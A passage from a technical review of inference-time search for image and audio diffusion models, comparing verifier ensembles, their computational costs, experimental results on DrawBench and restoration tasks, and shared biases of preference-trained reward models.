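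ReNO made the images for a given prompt more varied, whereas random search on ImageNet had reduced variety. The average DINO similarity between SD-Turbo images fell from 0.77 to 0.71. One-step generators produce unusually little variety to begin with, and Eyring and colleagues suspect that the optimisation adds structure to the noise that pushes the images apart. If so, the noise is no longer quite Gaussian, despite the regularisation term K.

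*Noise Hypernetworks* (2025), a successor to ReNO by several of the same researchers, aims to move computation from generation to training by teaching a network to adjust the starting noise. This brings the method closer to fine-tuning. ReNO starts afresh with each image, but an exploit the network learns could affect every image.

### What the verifiers cost

An NFE count doesn't include verifier evaluations. An ensemble of k verifiers needs kn evaluations to score n finished candidates. If the search also scores every candidate at c intermediate points, it needs kn(c + 1), or fewer if it discards some candidates along the way.

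This omission matters less when the verifiers are small. One denoising step of FLUX.1-dev takes 9.9 trillion operations, according to Yu and colleagues, while ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 together take 0.44 trillion. Turning the generator's internal representation into an image they can score takes another 1.2 trillion, but all three can use the same image. With SDXL, the conversion alone takes 5.0 trillion operations and a denoising step 6.0 trillion, so each intermediate check takes nearly as much computation as another step.

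Gradient search needs more time and memory for each extra verifier, because it has to calculate a gradient through every one. With SD-Turbo, using all four verifiers instead of CLIPScore alone raised the time per update from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and memory use from 10 to 15 GB.

Large VLMs can change which search method is best. Rawal and colleagues mainly used a VLM with 7 billion parameters and gave each search up to 300 seconds per prompt. At equal NFEs, a breadth-first search that scored unfinished images was slightly ahead of best-of-n at the largest budgets. At equal time, best-of-n won. The following scores for FLUX.1-dev on GenAI-Bench average performance over the whole 300 seconds:

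| Search method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.60 |
| Zero-order search | 0.57 |
| Depth-first search | 0.51 |
| Breadth-first search | 0.44 |

Best-of-n also beat the other three methods in all nine combinations of generator and benchmark. These tests used a single verifier. An ensemble with a VLM would probably make intermediate scoring even less attractive, while an ensemble of small verifiers would add much less delay.

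In the same study, a better use of the time was to generate drafts with less compute. The method skips some of the generator's layers and estimates the outputs of others from earlier steps, then finishes only the chosen draft at full quality. This raised the score from 0.60 to 0.68. The drafts still have to resemble finished images. When the shortcuts were chosen at random, the drafts were too degraded for the verifier to rank, and the results fell below ordinary best-of-n.

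### Screening before the expensive verifier

Another way to save time is to score every candidate with small verifiers and only a shortlist with the VLM. Suppose 120 seconds are available and the computer runs one step at a time. At Riise and colleagues' speeds, each candidate takes 0.8 seconds to generate, 0.058 seconds to score with their three small verifiers and 0.5 seconds to score with the VLM.

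| Plan | Candidates | Verifier evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Three small verifiers only | 139 | 417 |
| All four verifiers on every candidate | 88 | 352 |
| Three small verifiers, then the VLM on the best 20 | 128 | 404 |

Screening allows 128 candidates instead of 88. If the winning score grows by the same amount each time the number of candidates doubles, as Riise and colleagues found, those 40 extra candidates raise it by only about half as much as a doubling would. With a generator that takes 10 seconds per image, the budget allows 11 candidates with or without screening.

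The risk of discarding the right layout can easily outweigh this gain. If one image in 40 has that layout and the small verifiers can't detect it, a shortlist of 20 has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one correct image. If the VLM scores all 88 candidates instead, the chance that at least one is correct is about 89 percent.

Verifier hacking makes this worse, because the search can exploit the small-verifier stage alone. If one image in five has a flaw that makes all three small verifiers overrate it, about 26 of the 128 candidates will have that flaw, enough to fill the 20-place shortlist. Even if the VLM detects the flaw in all of them, it will have no better candidate to choose. Increasing n doesn't help, because it adds more flawed images without enlarging the shortlist. A developer could reserve five places for candidates drawn at random from the rest, which would almost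 certainly give the VLM some without the flaw. None of these studies tests that safeguard.

The final stage needs care too. When Rawal and colleagues asked their VLM for scores from 1 to 10, more than 80 percent of prompts ended in a tie for first place. In about 30 percent, at least 20 candidates shared the top score. They therefore kept the better half by score, compared neighbours in the ranking, halved the group again and compared all the remaining pairs. For 100 drafts, this takes 100 scores and 375 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 4,950. (The paper's estimate of about one and a half calls per draft is too low for a pool this large, because the last stage grows with the square of the pool.)

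A larger VLM didn't improve results within the time limit. The 72-billion-parameter version judged individual pairs better than the 7-billion version, but it was so slow that the search explored fewer candidates and got worse results. The 3-billion version was fast but not accurate enough.

### How many candidates to generate

In Yu and colleagues' best-of-n test, generating about five candidates gave two thirds of the score gain from generating 20, for each of the three verifiers used (ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2). Because the same verifiers selected the images, these figures show how quickly the scores rise, not how quickly the images improve.

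A score that stops rising can also signal a problem with the verifier. When Rawal and colleagues searched with ImageReward alone on a small generator, Wan 2.1 1.3B, the ImageReward score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of eight candidates, then stayed flat for the rest of the 300 seconds. They suspect that ImageReward favors a narrow kind of image and can no longer distinguish the leading candidates. But on FLUX.1-dev, Yu and colleagues found that the winning ImageReward score kept rising, from 1.32 with about five candidates to 1.50 with about 20. The useful number of candidates therefore depends on the generator as well as the verifier.

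A sensible starting point is random search with 8 to 16 finished candidates. The developer can then keep doubling the number as long as a judge not used in the selection still prefers the new winners. If the ensemble's scores keep rising after that judge no longer prefers the new winners, the search is probably selecting candidates that the ensemble overrates.

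## What the experiments found

Four studies tested average rank in enough detail to show its benefits and drawbacks. Two generated images from text prompts. The other two restored damaged photographs and low-quality recordings, and their researchers could compare the results with the undamaged originals.

### DrawBench with FLUX.1-dev

Ma and colleagues ran the DrawBench test from the previous section with each verifier alone as well as with the ensemble. These are the results of random search over 96 images for each of the 200 prompts, which cover 11 categories. The grader, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had no part in the selection:

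| Verifier used in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching by aesthetic score lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69, and searching by CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.68. The ensemble raised all three metrics and received Gemini's highest grade. ImageReward alone also raised all three, but it raised the aesthetic score only slightly.

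The ensemble's gains are more balanced, but it improves each metric less than a search using that metric alone. Searching by aesthetic score alone raised that score by 0.59 points, while the ensemble raised it by 0.27, about 46 percent as much. The ensemble achieved about 55 percent of the single-metric gain for CLIPScore and 72 percent for ImageReward. The CLIPScore percentage is rough because it comes from dividing 0.06 by 0.11, and the scores have only two decimals.

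### Why the three metrics can't show that hacking fell

The ensemble selected images for their high average rank on the same three metrics shown in its row, so the lack of any decline there does not prove that it resists verifier hacking. If the three verifiers gave every image random scores unrelated to quality, selecting by average rank would still raise all three scores, each by roughly 58 percent of the gain from a search on that score alone, but the images would be no better.

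The actual shares are close to what simple averaging predicts. If scores are normally distributed, searching with one verifier raises another verifier's score by ρ times as much as searching on that score directly, where ρ is the correlation between the two verifiers among candidates for the same prompt. The single-verifier rows contain both changes, and their ratio gives ρ. Aesthetic search changed CLIPScore by −0.02, compared with +0.11 from searching on CLIPScore directly, so ρ is −0.18. CLIPScore search changed the aesthetic score by −0.11, compared with +0.59 from direct search, which gives −0.19. Similarly, the correlation with ImageReward is about 0.03 for aesthetic score and about 0.34 for CLIPScore.

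For an equally weighted average of three standardised scores, the share of verifier 1's gain that survives is then

(1 + ρ₁₂ + ρ₁₃) / √(3 + 2(ρ₁₂ + ρ₁₃ + ρ₂₃)).

Average rank isn't quite the same as averaging standardised scores, but the formula fits well:

| Metric | Gain from searching on it alone | Gain from the ensemble | Share kept | Share the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 0.59 | 0.27 | 46% | 46% |
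| CLIPScore | 0.11 | 0.06 | 55% | 63% |
| ImageReward | 0.61 | 0.44 | 72% | 75% |

ImageReward keeps the most because its scores partly agree with CLIPScore's, so choosing images for one tends to raise the other. The aesthetic score keeps the least because choosing images for the other two barely raises it. These differences do not depend on whether the chosen images are good.

The single-verifier rows are more informative about hacking because each search used only one of the three metrics, so a fall in either of the other two is evidence of a trade-off. The ensemble search used all three, so the claim that combining verifiers gives better images depends on the Gemini grade, the only measure not used in that search.

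### What the Gemini grade adds

Searching with the ensemble raised Gemini's grade by 3.89 points, compared with 2.80 for ImageReward, 1.86 for CLIPScore and 1.75 for the aesthetic predictor. By this measure, searching 96 images with any one of these verifiers was still better than not searching, even with those that lowered each other's scores.

That limits what the experiment can say about hacking. The ensemble might score higher because it avoids exploits, or just because three verifiers together measure more of what Gemini was asked to judge. To separate these explanations, one would track the grade as the number of candidates grows. If it eventually fell under the aesthetic predictor and kept rising under the ensemble, the first explanation would look much better. Ma and colleagues give Gemini's grades at several search sizes for the ensemble only:

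| Aspect graded by Gemini | No search | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy to the prompt | 89.35 | 91.33 | 91.95 | 93.83 |
| Originality | 67.58 | 68.49 | 71.52 | 75.38 |
| Visual quality | 93.00 | 93.42 | 93.76 | 93.57 |
| Internal consistency | 97.04 | 96.99 | 97.24 | 97.04 |
| Emotional resonance | 73.99 | 75.31 | 76.30 | 79.34 |
| Overall | 84.29 | 85.17 | 86.42 | 88.08 |

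The overall grade was still rising at 64 candidates, so there is no sign that the ensemble had started to select worse images. Accuracy also rose, and it would probably have fallen if the ensemble had mainly exploited the aesthetic predictor.

However, more than two thirds of the total improvement across the five aspects came from originality and emotional resonance. That suits someone who wants a striking picture, but perhaps not someone who wants a plain diagram. The aesthetic predictor favours stylised images, which may have helped raise both grades. Visual quality and internal consistency, the grades one would expect broken hands and other artefacts to lower, barely changed. Gemini already gave ordinary FLUX images 93 and 97 for these, so there was little room for improvement to show. Its grading may also be too lenient to detect damage.

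On PixArt-Σ, a smaller diffusion model, the ensemble raised the overall grade from 84.67 to 87.55 with 64 candidates. Accuracy improved slightly more than originality (4.70 points against 4.50), so whether originality improves more than accuracy seems to depend partly on the generator.

The ensemble's lead of 1.09 points over ImageReward could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues report no error bars or human ratings, and they generated only one chosen image per prompt with each method. If the difference between two methods' grades on the same prompt had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average difference over 200 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.7. The ensemble's gain over no search would then be more than five standard errors, but its lead over ImageReward would be only about one and a half.

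The ensemble also beat ImageReward when the team switched to local search, by 1.03 points with zero-order search and 0.51 with search over paths. All three comparisons used the same prompts and grader, so they aren't independent, but the repeated lead makes pure chance less likely. The ensemble probably suits DrawBench slightly better than ImageReward alone does, because DrawBench covers a wide range of prompts and the grader scores several qualities, which favours a broad verifier. ImageReward did better on T2I-CompBench, which tests only how well images match their prompts.

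### A generator already trained on preferences

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the rule still works on a generator already trained on human preferences. They used a version of SDXL fine-tuned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of images to favour the one people preferred. The pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, the data behind PickScore, so the team replaced ImageReward with PickScore in the ensemble. The search budget was 1,280 NFEs per prompt, enough for 32 candidates at 40 NFEs each.

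| Generator | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 5.56 | 0.73 | 22.39 |
| SDXL with DPO | 5.59 | 0.74 | 22.54 |
| SDXL with DPO and search | 5.66 | 0.76 | 23.54 |

Search raised PickScore by 1.00, compared with 0.15 from the fine-tuning. Taken at face value, PickScore's probability formula predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring image about 54 percent of the time with a lead of 0.15, and about 73 percent with a lead of 1.00. The second figure is probably too high, because search picks out images with inflated PickScores.

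This experiment shows that search can still substantially improve a fine-tuned generator's verifier scores. It provides almost no evidence about hacking, because all three metrics took part in the selection, Gemini didn't grade the images, and there is no row for searching with PickScore alone. The missing PickScore row matters because PickScore and the generator learned from the same data. If that data has a bias towards pretty images, the generator may have acquired it in training, and the search could then select for it again.

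### The same rule on Infinity-2B

Riise and colleagues repeated the comparison on DrawBench with the autoregressive model Infinity-2B. They used the same three verifiers and the same average rank, but generated up to 390 images per prompt. These are the results of random search with 390:

| Verifier used in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
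| Aesthetic | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| CLIPScore | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| ImageReward | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| Ensemble | 6.53 | 0.75 | 1.28 |

Aesthetic search did more damage here than on FLUX. CLIPScore fell by 0.04, compared with 0.02 in Ma and colleagues' FLUX test, and ImageReward fell instead of rising slightly. Most of the damage had already occurred with only 54 candidates, when CLIPScore was 0.68 and ImageReward was 0.88.

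In one example of such a trade-off, the prompt was "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat". From 390 images, the aesthetic verifier selected an attractive one with no ring. The other verifiers selected images that followed the prompt better but had badly drawn hands.

The ensemble again raised all three metrics. It kept about 42 percent of the aesthetic gain, 44 percent of the CLIPScore gain and 59 percent of the ImageReward gain, somewhat less than on FLUX but in the same order. With fewer candidates, though, the results of random search are uneven:

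| Candidates | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Shares of the three gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 6.31 | 0.73 | 1.21 | 29%, 29%, 57% |
| 195 | 6.31 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 25%, 13%, 41% |
| 390 | 6.53 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 42%, 44%, 59% |

Going from 54 to 195 candidates left the aesthetic score unchanged and lowered the other two, although more candidates should give the ensemble better options on average. The small falls could be chance. When CLIPScore was used to choose, the ImageReward score also went from 1.08 to 1.13 to 1.09 as the search grew. The rise in aesthetic score from 195 to 390 candidates is less likely to be chance, because the ensemble gained 0.22 while searching by aesthetic score alone gained only 0.11 from the same doubling. Riise and colleagues don't explain this rise.

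The beam search results are much more consistent than those from random search. At each of Infinity's 13 scales, beam search continues the best partial images in several ways, completes them all, scores the finished images and keeps the best. With 54, 195 and 390 images, the ensemble kept 45 to 51 percent of the aesthetic gain, 50 to 58 percent of the CLIPScore gain and 76 to 77 percent of the ImageReward gain. These shares are close to the 46, 55 and 72 percent on FLUX, which suggests that the low shares in random search with 54 and 195 candidates are peculiar to those runs.

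The trade-off between the three verifiers also appears with a very different kind of generator. This comparison doesn't show whether the images improved, because it had no equivalent of the Gemini grade and every number in it comes from one of the three verifiers that made up the ensemble.

### Restoring damaged photographs

In *Tuning Real-World Image Restoration at Inference*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) damaged photographs themselves, repaired them with a version of FLUX.1-dev adapted for restoration, and compared the repairs with the originals. CLIPScore and ImageReward need a prompt, so a vision-language model first captions a roughly cleaned-up copy of the damaged picture. The search works much like search over paths, and each round keeps the variants with the best average rank on aesthetic score, CLIPScore and ImageReward. The standard setting uses four rounds with seven variants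 each. The team tried each verifier alone, every pair and all three together, and evaluated the results with six metrics not used for selection. LPIPS and DISTS measure how different each repair looks from its original, while FID compares the full set of repairs with the full set of originals. MANIQA, MUSIQ and CLIPIQA rate each repair without using the original.

| Verifiers used | LPIPS (lower is better) | DISTS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | MANIQA | MUSIQ | CLIPIQA |
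|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.4015 | 0.1643 | 22.91 | 0.6032 | 71.47 | 0.6946 |
| Aesthetic | 0.3872 | 0.1662 | 23.25 | 0.6224 | 72.57 | 0.7128 |
| CLIPScore | 0.3824 | 0.1524 | 21.04 | 0.5774 | 69.88 | 0.6982 |
| ImageReward | 0.3789 | 0.1564 | 21.98 | 0.5842 | 70.64 | 0.6874 |
| Aesthetic and CLIPScore | 0.3820 | 0.1518 | 20.58 | 0.6302 | 73.24 | 0.7181 |
| Aesthetic and ImageReward | 0.3762 | 0.1558 | 21.76 | 0.6483 | 73.65 | 0.7308 |
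| CLIPScore and ImageReward | 0.3752 | 0.1448 | 20.25 | 0.5964 | 70.98 | 0.7064 |
| All three | 0.3721 | 0.1406 | 19.82 | 0.6658 | 74.21 | 0.7389 |

The results on these six metrics are better evidence than the DrawBench scores, because the verifiers didn't select by any of them. Each verifier alone made at least two of the metrics worse than no search. The aesthetic predictor worsened DISTS and FID, so the images it chose were less like the original photographs. CLIPScore and ImageReward each improved the resemblance to the originals but lowered MANIQA and MUSIQ. Both pairs that included the aesthetic predictor beat no search on all six metrics. CLIPScore and ImageReward together still did worse than no search on MANIQA and MUSIQ.

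All three verifiers together did best on every metric. Adding a second or third verifier always improved all six metrics. Even DISTS and FID, which the aesthetic predictor had worsened on its own, improved when it was added to the other two.

The ensemble did better than the average of its verifiers' separate effects would predict. On MANIQA, for example, search with CLIPScore alone scored 0.026 below no search and ImageReward alone scored 0.019 below, while the aesthetic predictor alone scored 0.019 above. Averaging these effects would put the ensemble slightly below no search, but it scored 0.063 above.

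One explanation is that a very high score from a single verifier often suggests a flawed image, while fairly high scores from all three suggest a good one. Verifier ensembles are based on this reasoning, and if the explanation is right, this result would be some of the strongest evidence for it. Alternatively, part of the pattern may come from variation between runs. Bai and colleagues give no error bars, and their table omits the search budget for the single verifiers and pairs, so a replication would be valuable.

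More search with the full ensemble also kept improving the results. At 40 times the compute of a single restoration, LPIPS fell to 0.3675, MUSIQ rose to 76.33, and the other four metrics improved. The team didn't run the single verifiers at that budget, so the result doesn't show where they would have started to fail.

The verifier comparison doesn't include PSNR or any other measure of exact fidelity, so it can't show whether the ensemble made pixel fidelity better or worse. PSNR measures how closely individual pixels match the original. On this dataset, it was 15.02 for the complete method and 16.87 for FaithDiff, an earlier restoration method. Bai and colleagues reasonably argue that PSNR is a poor guide to how good a picture looks, but someone restoring a licence plate or a medical scan cares whether the details are correct.

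In the study's human evaluation, 64 people compared restored versions of 50 images and ranked the complete method first for 80 percent of the images. The method was compared with five other restoration systems, so the result doesn't show that people preferred the ensemble's choices to those of a single verifier.

### Restoring missing frequencies in sound

The other restoration study deals with audio, but it uses the same search and the same average rank. It also tracks verifier hacking as the number of candidates grows, which the image studies mostly don't do. In *Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution* (AAAI 2026), Jin, Ye and colleagues started from recordings with nothing above 4 or 8 kHz and used a diffusion model, AudioSR, to fill in the missing high frequencies. Many different sounds fit the same muffled recording, so the model can easily generate the wrong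 one.

For speech, they combined three verifiers. The first is an aesthetic model that rates how good a recording sounds. The second measures how closely the voice resembles another recording of the same speaker. The third runs speech recognition and counts word errors against the correct transcript. They generated 120 candidates for each of 200 recordings. These are the results for random search on 4 kHz speech:

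| Verifier used | Aesthetic score | Speaker similarity | Word error rate (lower is better) | Distance from the true spectrum (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4 kHz recording | 4.74 | 0.510 | 0.125 | 3.15 |
| No search | 4.74 | 0.370 | 0.263 | 1.73 |
| Aesthetic | 5.23 | 0.493 | 0.144 | 1.67 |
| Speaker similarity | 5.11 | 0.573 | 0.161 | 1.67 |
| Word errors | 5.05 | 0.463 | 0.099 | 1.70 |
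| Ensemble | 5.20 | 0.540 | 0.106 | 1.67 |

Without search, AudioSR made speech harder to recognise, more than doubling the word error rate of the muffled original. Searching with any of the verifiers removed most of the added errors. With the aesthetic or speaker verifier, though, adding candidates beyond about 8 to 16 reduced word errors less or even increased them, which Jin and colleagues identify as verifier hacking. At 120 candidates, searches with either verifier still produced far fewer word errors than no search, but more than the original recording had.

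The ensemble avoided the problem and brought the word error rate down to 0.106. It kept 94 percent of the possible improvement in aesthetic score, 84 percent in speaker similarity and 96 percent in word error rate. These shares are far higher than on DrawBench because the verifiers agree more. A badly garbled recording sounds unpleasant, doesn't resemble the speaker and causes speech recognition errors, so rejecting it improves all three scores.

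But one of the ensemble's three verifiers selected for low word errors, so it is useful but hardly surprising that word errors stayed low. A harder test, which the study doesn't report, would combine only the aesthetic and speaker verifiers and check whether word errors still rose. The word-error verifier also needs a transcript of what the person said, which a user restoring an old recording may not have.

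The distance from the true spectrum is the independent measure here, because none of the verifiers in the ensemble could use the original high-frequency sound. On 4 kHz speech, the ensemble's distance was 1.67, the same as with the aesthetic verifier alone. It was a little better for 4 kHz music and sound effects, where the ensemble combined the aesthetic verifier with CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP that compares a recording with a caption:

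| Recordings | No search | Aesthetic verifier alone | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 4 kHz | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Speech, 8 kHz | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| Music, 4 kHz | 2.20 | 2.14 | 2.09 |
| Music, 8 kHz | 2.05 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Sound effects, 4 kHz | 2.86 | 2.67 | 2.65 |
| Sound effects, 8 kHz | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.48 |

The ensemble's largest advantage over the aesthetic verifier is 0.05, and it does slightly worse on 8 kHz speech. It looks safer than CLAP alone, which raised the distance on 8 kHz sound effects to 2.53, worse than no search. Jin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CLAP suits sound effects at this setting. CLAP search gave the highest CLAP score there, but that isn't independent evidence of improvement, because the search used CLAP to choose its outputs.

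Local search with the ensemble did slightly better than random search on this measure for 8 kHz speech, at 1.53. The 2025 preprint of the same study suggests that a narrower search reduces the risk of hacking when the candidates already differ little. The result fits that explanation, but the difference is only 0.02.

The ensemble made only a small gain on the spectrum measure, where it matched the aesthetic verifier, but it had fewer word errors (0.106 compared with 0.144). When the team let the search choose candidates by their distance from the true spectrum, that distance fell but word errors often rose. A recording can therefore be close to the original overall and still lose the consonants that make a word recognisable. For a listener who needs to understand the speech, the reduction in word errors probably matters more than the identical spectral distances.

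## Errors that all the verifiers share

Averaging can't remove an error that every verifier in the ensemble makes. A simple model shows how much this limits an ensemble and why adding more verifiers of the same kind soon stops helping.

### How much averaging can remove

Suppose verifier j gives a candidate the score

sⱼ = q + c + eⱼ,

where q is the candidate's true quality, c is an error that all the verifiers make, and eⱼ is a private error that only verifier j makes. The three parts are independent and follow bell curves, with variances of 1 for quality, 0.5 for the shared error and 1.5 for each private error. The mean score of k verifiers then has variance

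V = 1 + 0.5 + 1.5/k.

Adding verifiers shrinks only the last term. With 100 candidates, the winner's mean score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean of all candidates. Each part contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance, so a part with variance v contributes 2.51 × v/√V:

| Verifiers | Winner's lead in score | True quality | Shared error | Private error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
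| 1 | 4.35 | 1.45 | 0.72 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 3.22 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Very many | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0 |

Going from one verifier to three raises the winner's quality from 1.45 to 1.77. A single verifier would need more than 500 candidates to do as well. Each verifier after the third adds less, and even an unlimited number reaches only 2.05, compared with 2.51 for a verifier that makes no errors.

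The shared error in the winner also grows, from 0.72 to 1.02. Averaging removes most of the noise private to each verifier, so the search selects more strongly for both quality and the shared error. The winner gets better overall, but it also shows more of the features that the verifiers overrate.

Adding a verifier with unrelated errors helps much more than adding another similar one. Suppose a developer has three of these verifiers and adds a fourth that is equally inaccurate (its error has variance 2) but shares no error with the others. With equal weights, the winner's quality rises to 1.93. A fourth verifier of the original kind would raise it only to 1.83, and the developer would need eight of that kind in total to reach 1.93.

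Measuring how closely the verifiers agree doesn't show how large their shared error is. In this model, any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, because quality and shared error together make up half of each score's variance. The correlation would be the same if quality had variance 0.5 and the shared error had variance 1, although the ensemble would then be much worse. The correlations implied by Ma and colleagues' DrawBench results, such as 0.34 between CLIPScore and ImageReward, could likewise come from quality, shared error or both. Separating the two requires testing the verifiers on images for which the right answer is known.

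### When more search lowers quality

In this model, a larger search always improves the selected sample, because quality and shared error grow together. This result depends on two assumptions that may be false.

One assumption behind combining verifiers is that very large errors are rare. Gui and colleagues showed that, with a single verifier, heavy-tailed errors can make quality level off or fall back as the search grows. Averaging the verifiers' ranks limits the damage if only one verifier makes the huge error, but not if all of them do.

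The other assumption is that the shared error is unrelated to quality. Suppose instead that it has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality. The shared error then falls by 1.2 points, on average, for each extra point of quality, so better images tend to get lower scores. With one verifier and 100 candidates, the winner is 0.25 standard deviations worse than an average candidate. With very many verifiers it is 0.31 worse, because their private errors no longer add noise to a ranking that favors worse images. With very many verifiers and 1,000 candidates, it is 0.40 worse.

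In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) report a real case of a bias that opposes what the user wants. They gave several generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO, the gradient search described earlier, to raise the HPSv2.1 score. With PixArt-α, the score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, so the search worked by the verifier's measure. But the face's attractiveness, as estimated by a separate model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. With SDXL-Turbo, the estimated attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

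They used only one verifier. Whether an ensemble would have prevented this depends on whether the other verifiers also favour attractive faces.

### A taste for attractive faces

Most of the preference-trained verifiers do. Mannering and colleagues took 100 photographs of faces and edited each of 40 attributes separately, at four random strengths, which gave 16,000 images. They then measured how closely each verifier's score followed the strength of the edit, using the caption "a photo of a face" where a verifier needed one:

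| Verifier | Correlation with attractiveness | Place among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |
| Aesthetic predictor | Not reported | Below 5th |
| CLIP | Not reported | Below 5th |

This pattern more likely comes from training on people's choices between images, the one thing the verifiers that show it have in common, than from shared networks. Shared networks can't fully explain it. Plain CLIP doesn't show the pattern, although PickScore and HPSv2.1 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. HPSv3 shows it, although *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes HPSv3 as built on a quite different model, Qwen2.5-VL.

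A study of 47 people by Mannering and colleagues supports this explanation. Participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, so that generation faults couldn't affect the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when they were asked about image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

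The wording of the questions put to annotators may also explain why ImageReward is less affected, since its annotators were asked about prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness. When each image had a detailed caption written by a language model, ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness disappeared, while some correlation remained for the other preference models.

The bias is smaller in ordinary use than the editing test suggests. When the four most affected verifiers scored images from five generators with the images' actual prompts, the correlation between estimated attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. But it was positive every time, and small preferences in the same direction add up in a search over many candidates.

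PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 share a preference for portraits that has nothing to do with the prompt, so an ensemble of the three would have this bias too, even though their networks are fairly varied. Replacing one of them with ImageReward would probably help.

These verifiers are not equally biased against every kind of unattractive picture. *Position* (2025), a paper on deliberately ugly or flawed images, tested whether verifiers would choose such an image when the prompt asked for it. PickScore was right 85.1 percent of the time and ImageReward 76.2 percent, but HPSv2.1 only 56.5 percent. PickScore can therefore favour attractive faces and still choose unattractive art when the prompt asks for it.

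### Race and gender

ImageReward is a much less useful safeguard against racial bias. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested how optimising the starting noise changes the people in an image (*Bias at the End of the Score*, 2026). They first looked for noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". Then they ran ReNO with a single verifier and the same neutral prompt, and classified the person's apparent race before and after.

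Searching for higher HPS scores changed the apparent race from non-White to White in 89.2 percent of the images that started as non-White, compared with 76.1 percent for ImageReward and 36.2 percent for plain CLIP. People who started as White nearly always stayed White. Reversing the search to lower the scores mostly left the apparent race of non-White people unchanged, so the shift toward White doesn't seem to be a side effect of altering the noise.

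HPS is built on CLIP and ImageReward on BLIP, so here two verifiers from different families share a bias. Abdel Magid and colleagues found the same agreement when they scored existing sets of matched images instead of running a search. Both verifiers ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for prompts containing words such as "dishonest". An ensemble of the two would almost certainly keep this bias.

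Their training data may be part of the reason, because both datasets include prompts from DiffusionDB. The people who compared the images may also have had similar preferences. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) as evidence that the preference data behind HPS and PickScore already favours some genders and races over others. This evidence does not establish how much each factor contributes.

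ImageReward and CLIP share another bias, toward images of men. Searching with ImageReward turned more than 39 percent of the images first classified as women into images classified as men, and searching with CLIP did so for more than 26 percent. Searching with PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

For these measurements, Abdel Magid and colleagues classified race and gender with a CLIP image encoder, which may share errors with the verifiers, especially with CLIP itself. Tests that only recolour skin can also mislead. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tested the aesthetic predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, and found an apparent preference for darker skin on synthetic faces. On 210 real faces, the preference disappeared, and changing the skin tone in either direction lowered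 the score. The verifiers were mostly reacting to the editing, but this doesn't explain why people's race, and not just their skin tone, changes during a search.

### Faults that no verifier measures

Sometimes the verifiers all miss the same fault without preferring it. If 30 percent of the candidates have a fault that doesn't affect any score, the selected candidate will have it about 30 percent of the time, regardless of the number of verifiers or the size of the search. If the verifiers shared a preference for the fault, that percentage would rise as the search grew.

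Spatial relations were nearly such a blind spot for the three small verifiers in Riise and colleagues' test. Counting was less of a problem, since CLIPScore and ImageReward both gave some improvement.

Using a different network may not fix these blind spots. *Arena-T2I Hard* partly attributes PickScore's preference for visual appeal over the details of the prompt to the instructions given to PickScore's annotators, which asked for only one overall verdict per pair of images. That verdict doesn't record that an image looked better but had the wrong number of chairs. Preference models built on other networks can therefore have the same problem if they were trained on the same kind of verdict.

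### What happens when training uses several verifiers

Research on language models had already found that shared errors limit ensembles. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined several reward models that differed in their random seeds. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members sometimes rewarded the same flaw. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warned that repeated training can worsen the problem, as models and their evaluators adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots.

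Later image studies found a similar limit. They trained generators instead of searching over noise, so they optimised against the verifiers far more strongly than best-of-n does. They are therefore better evidence of which faults a combination fails to penalise than of how often a search over 100 candidates would select images with those faults.

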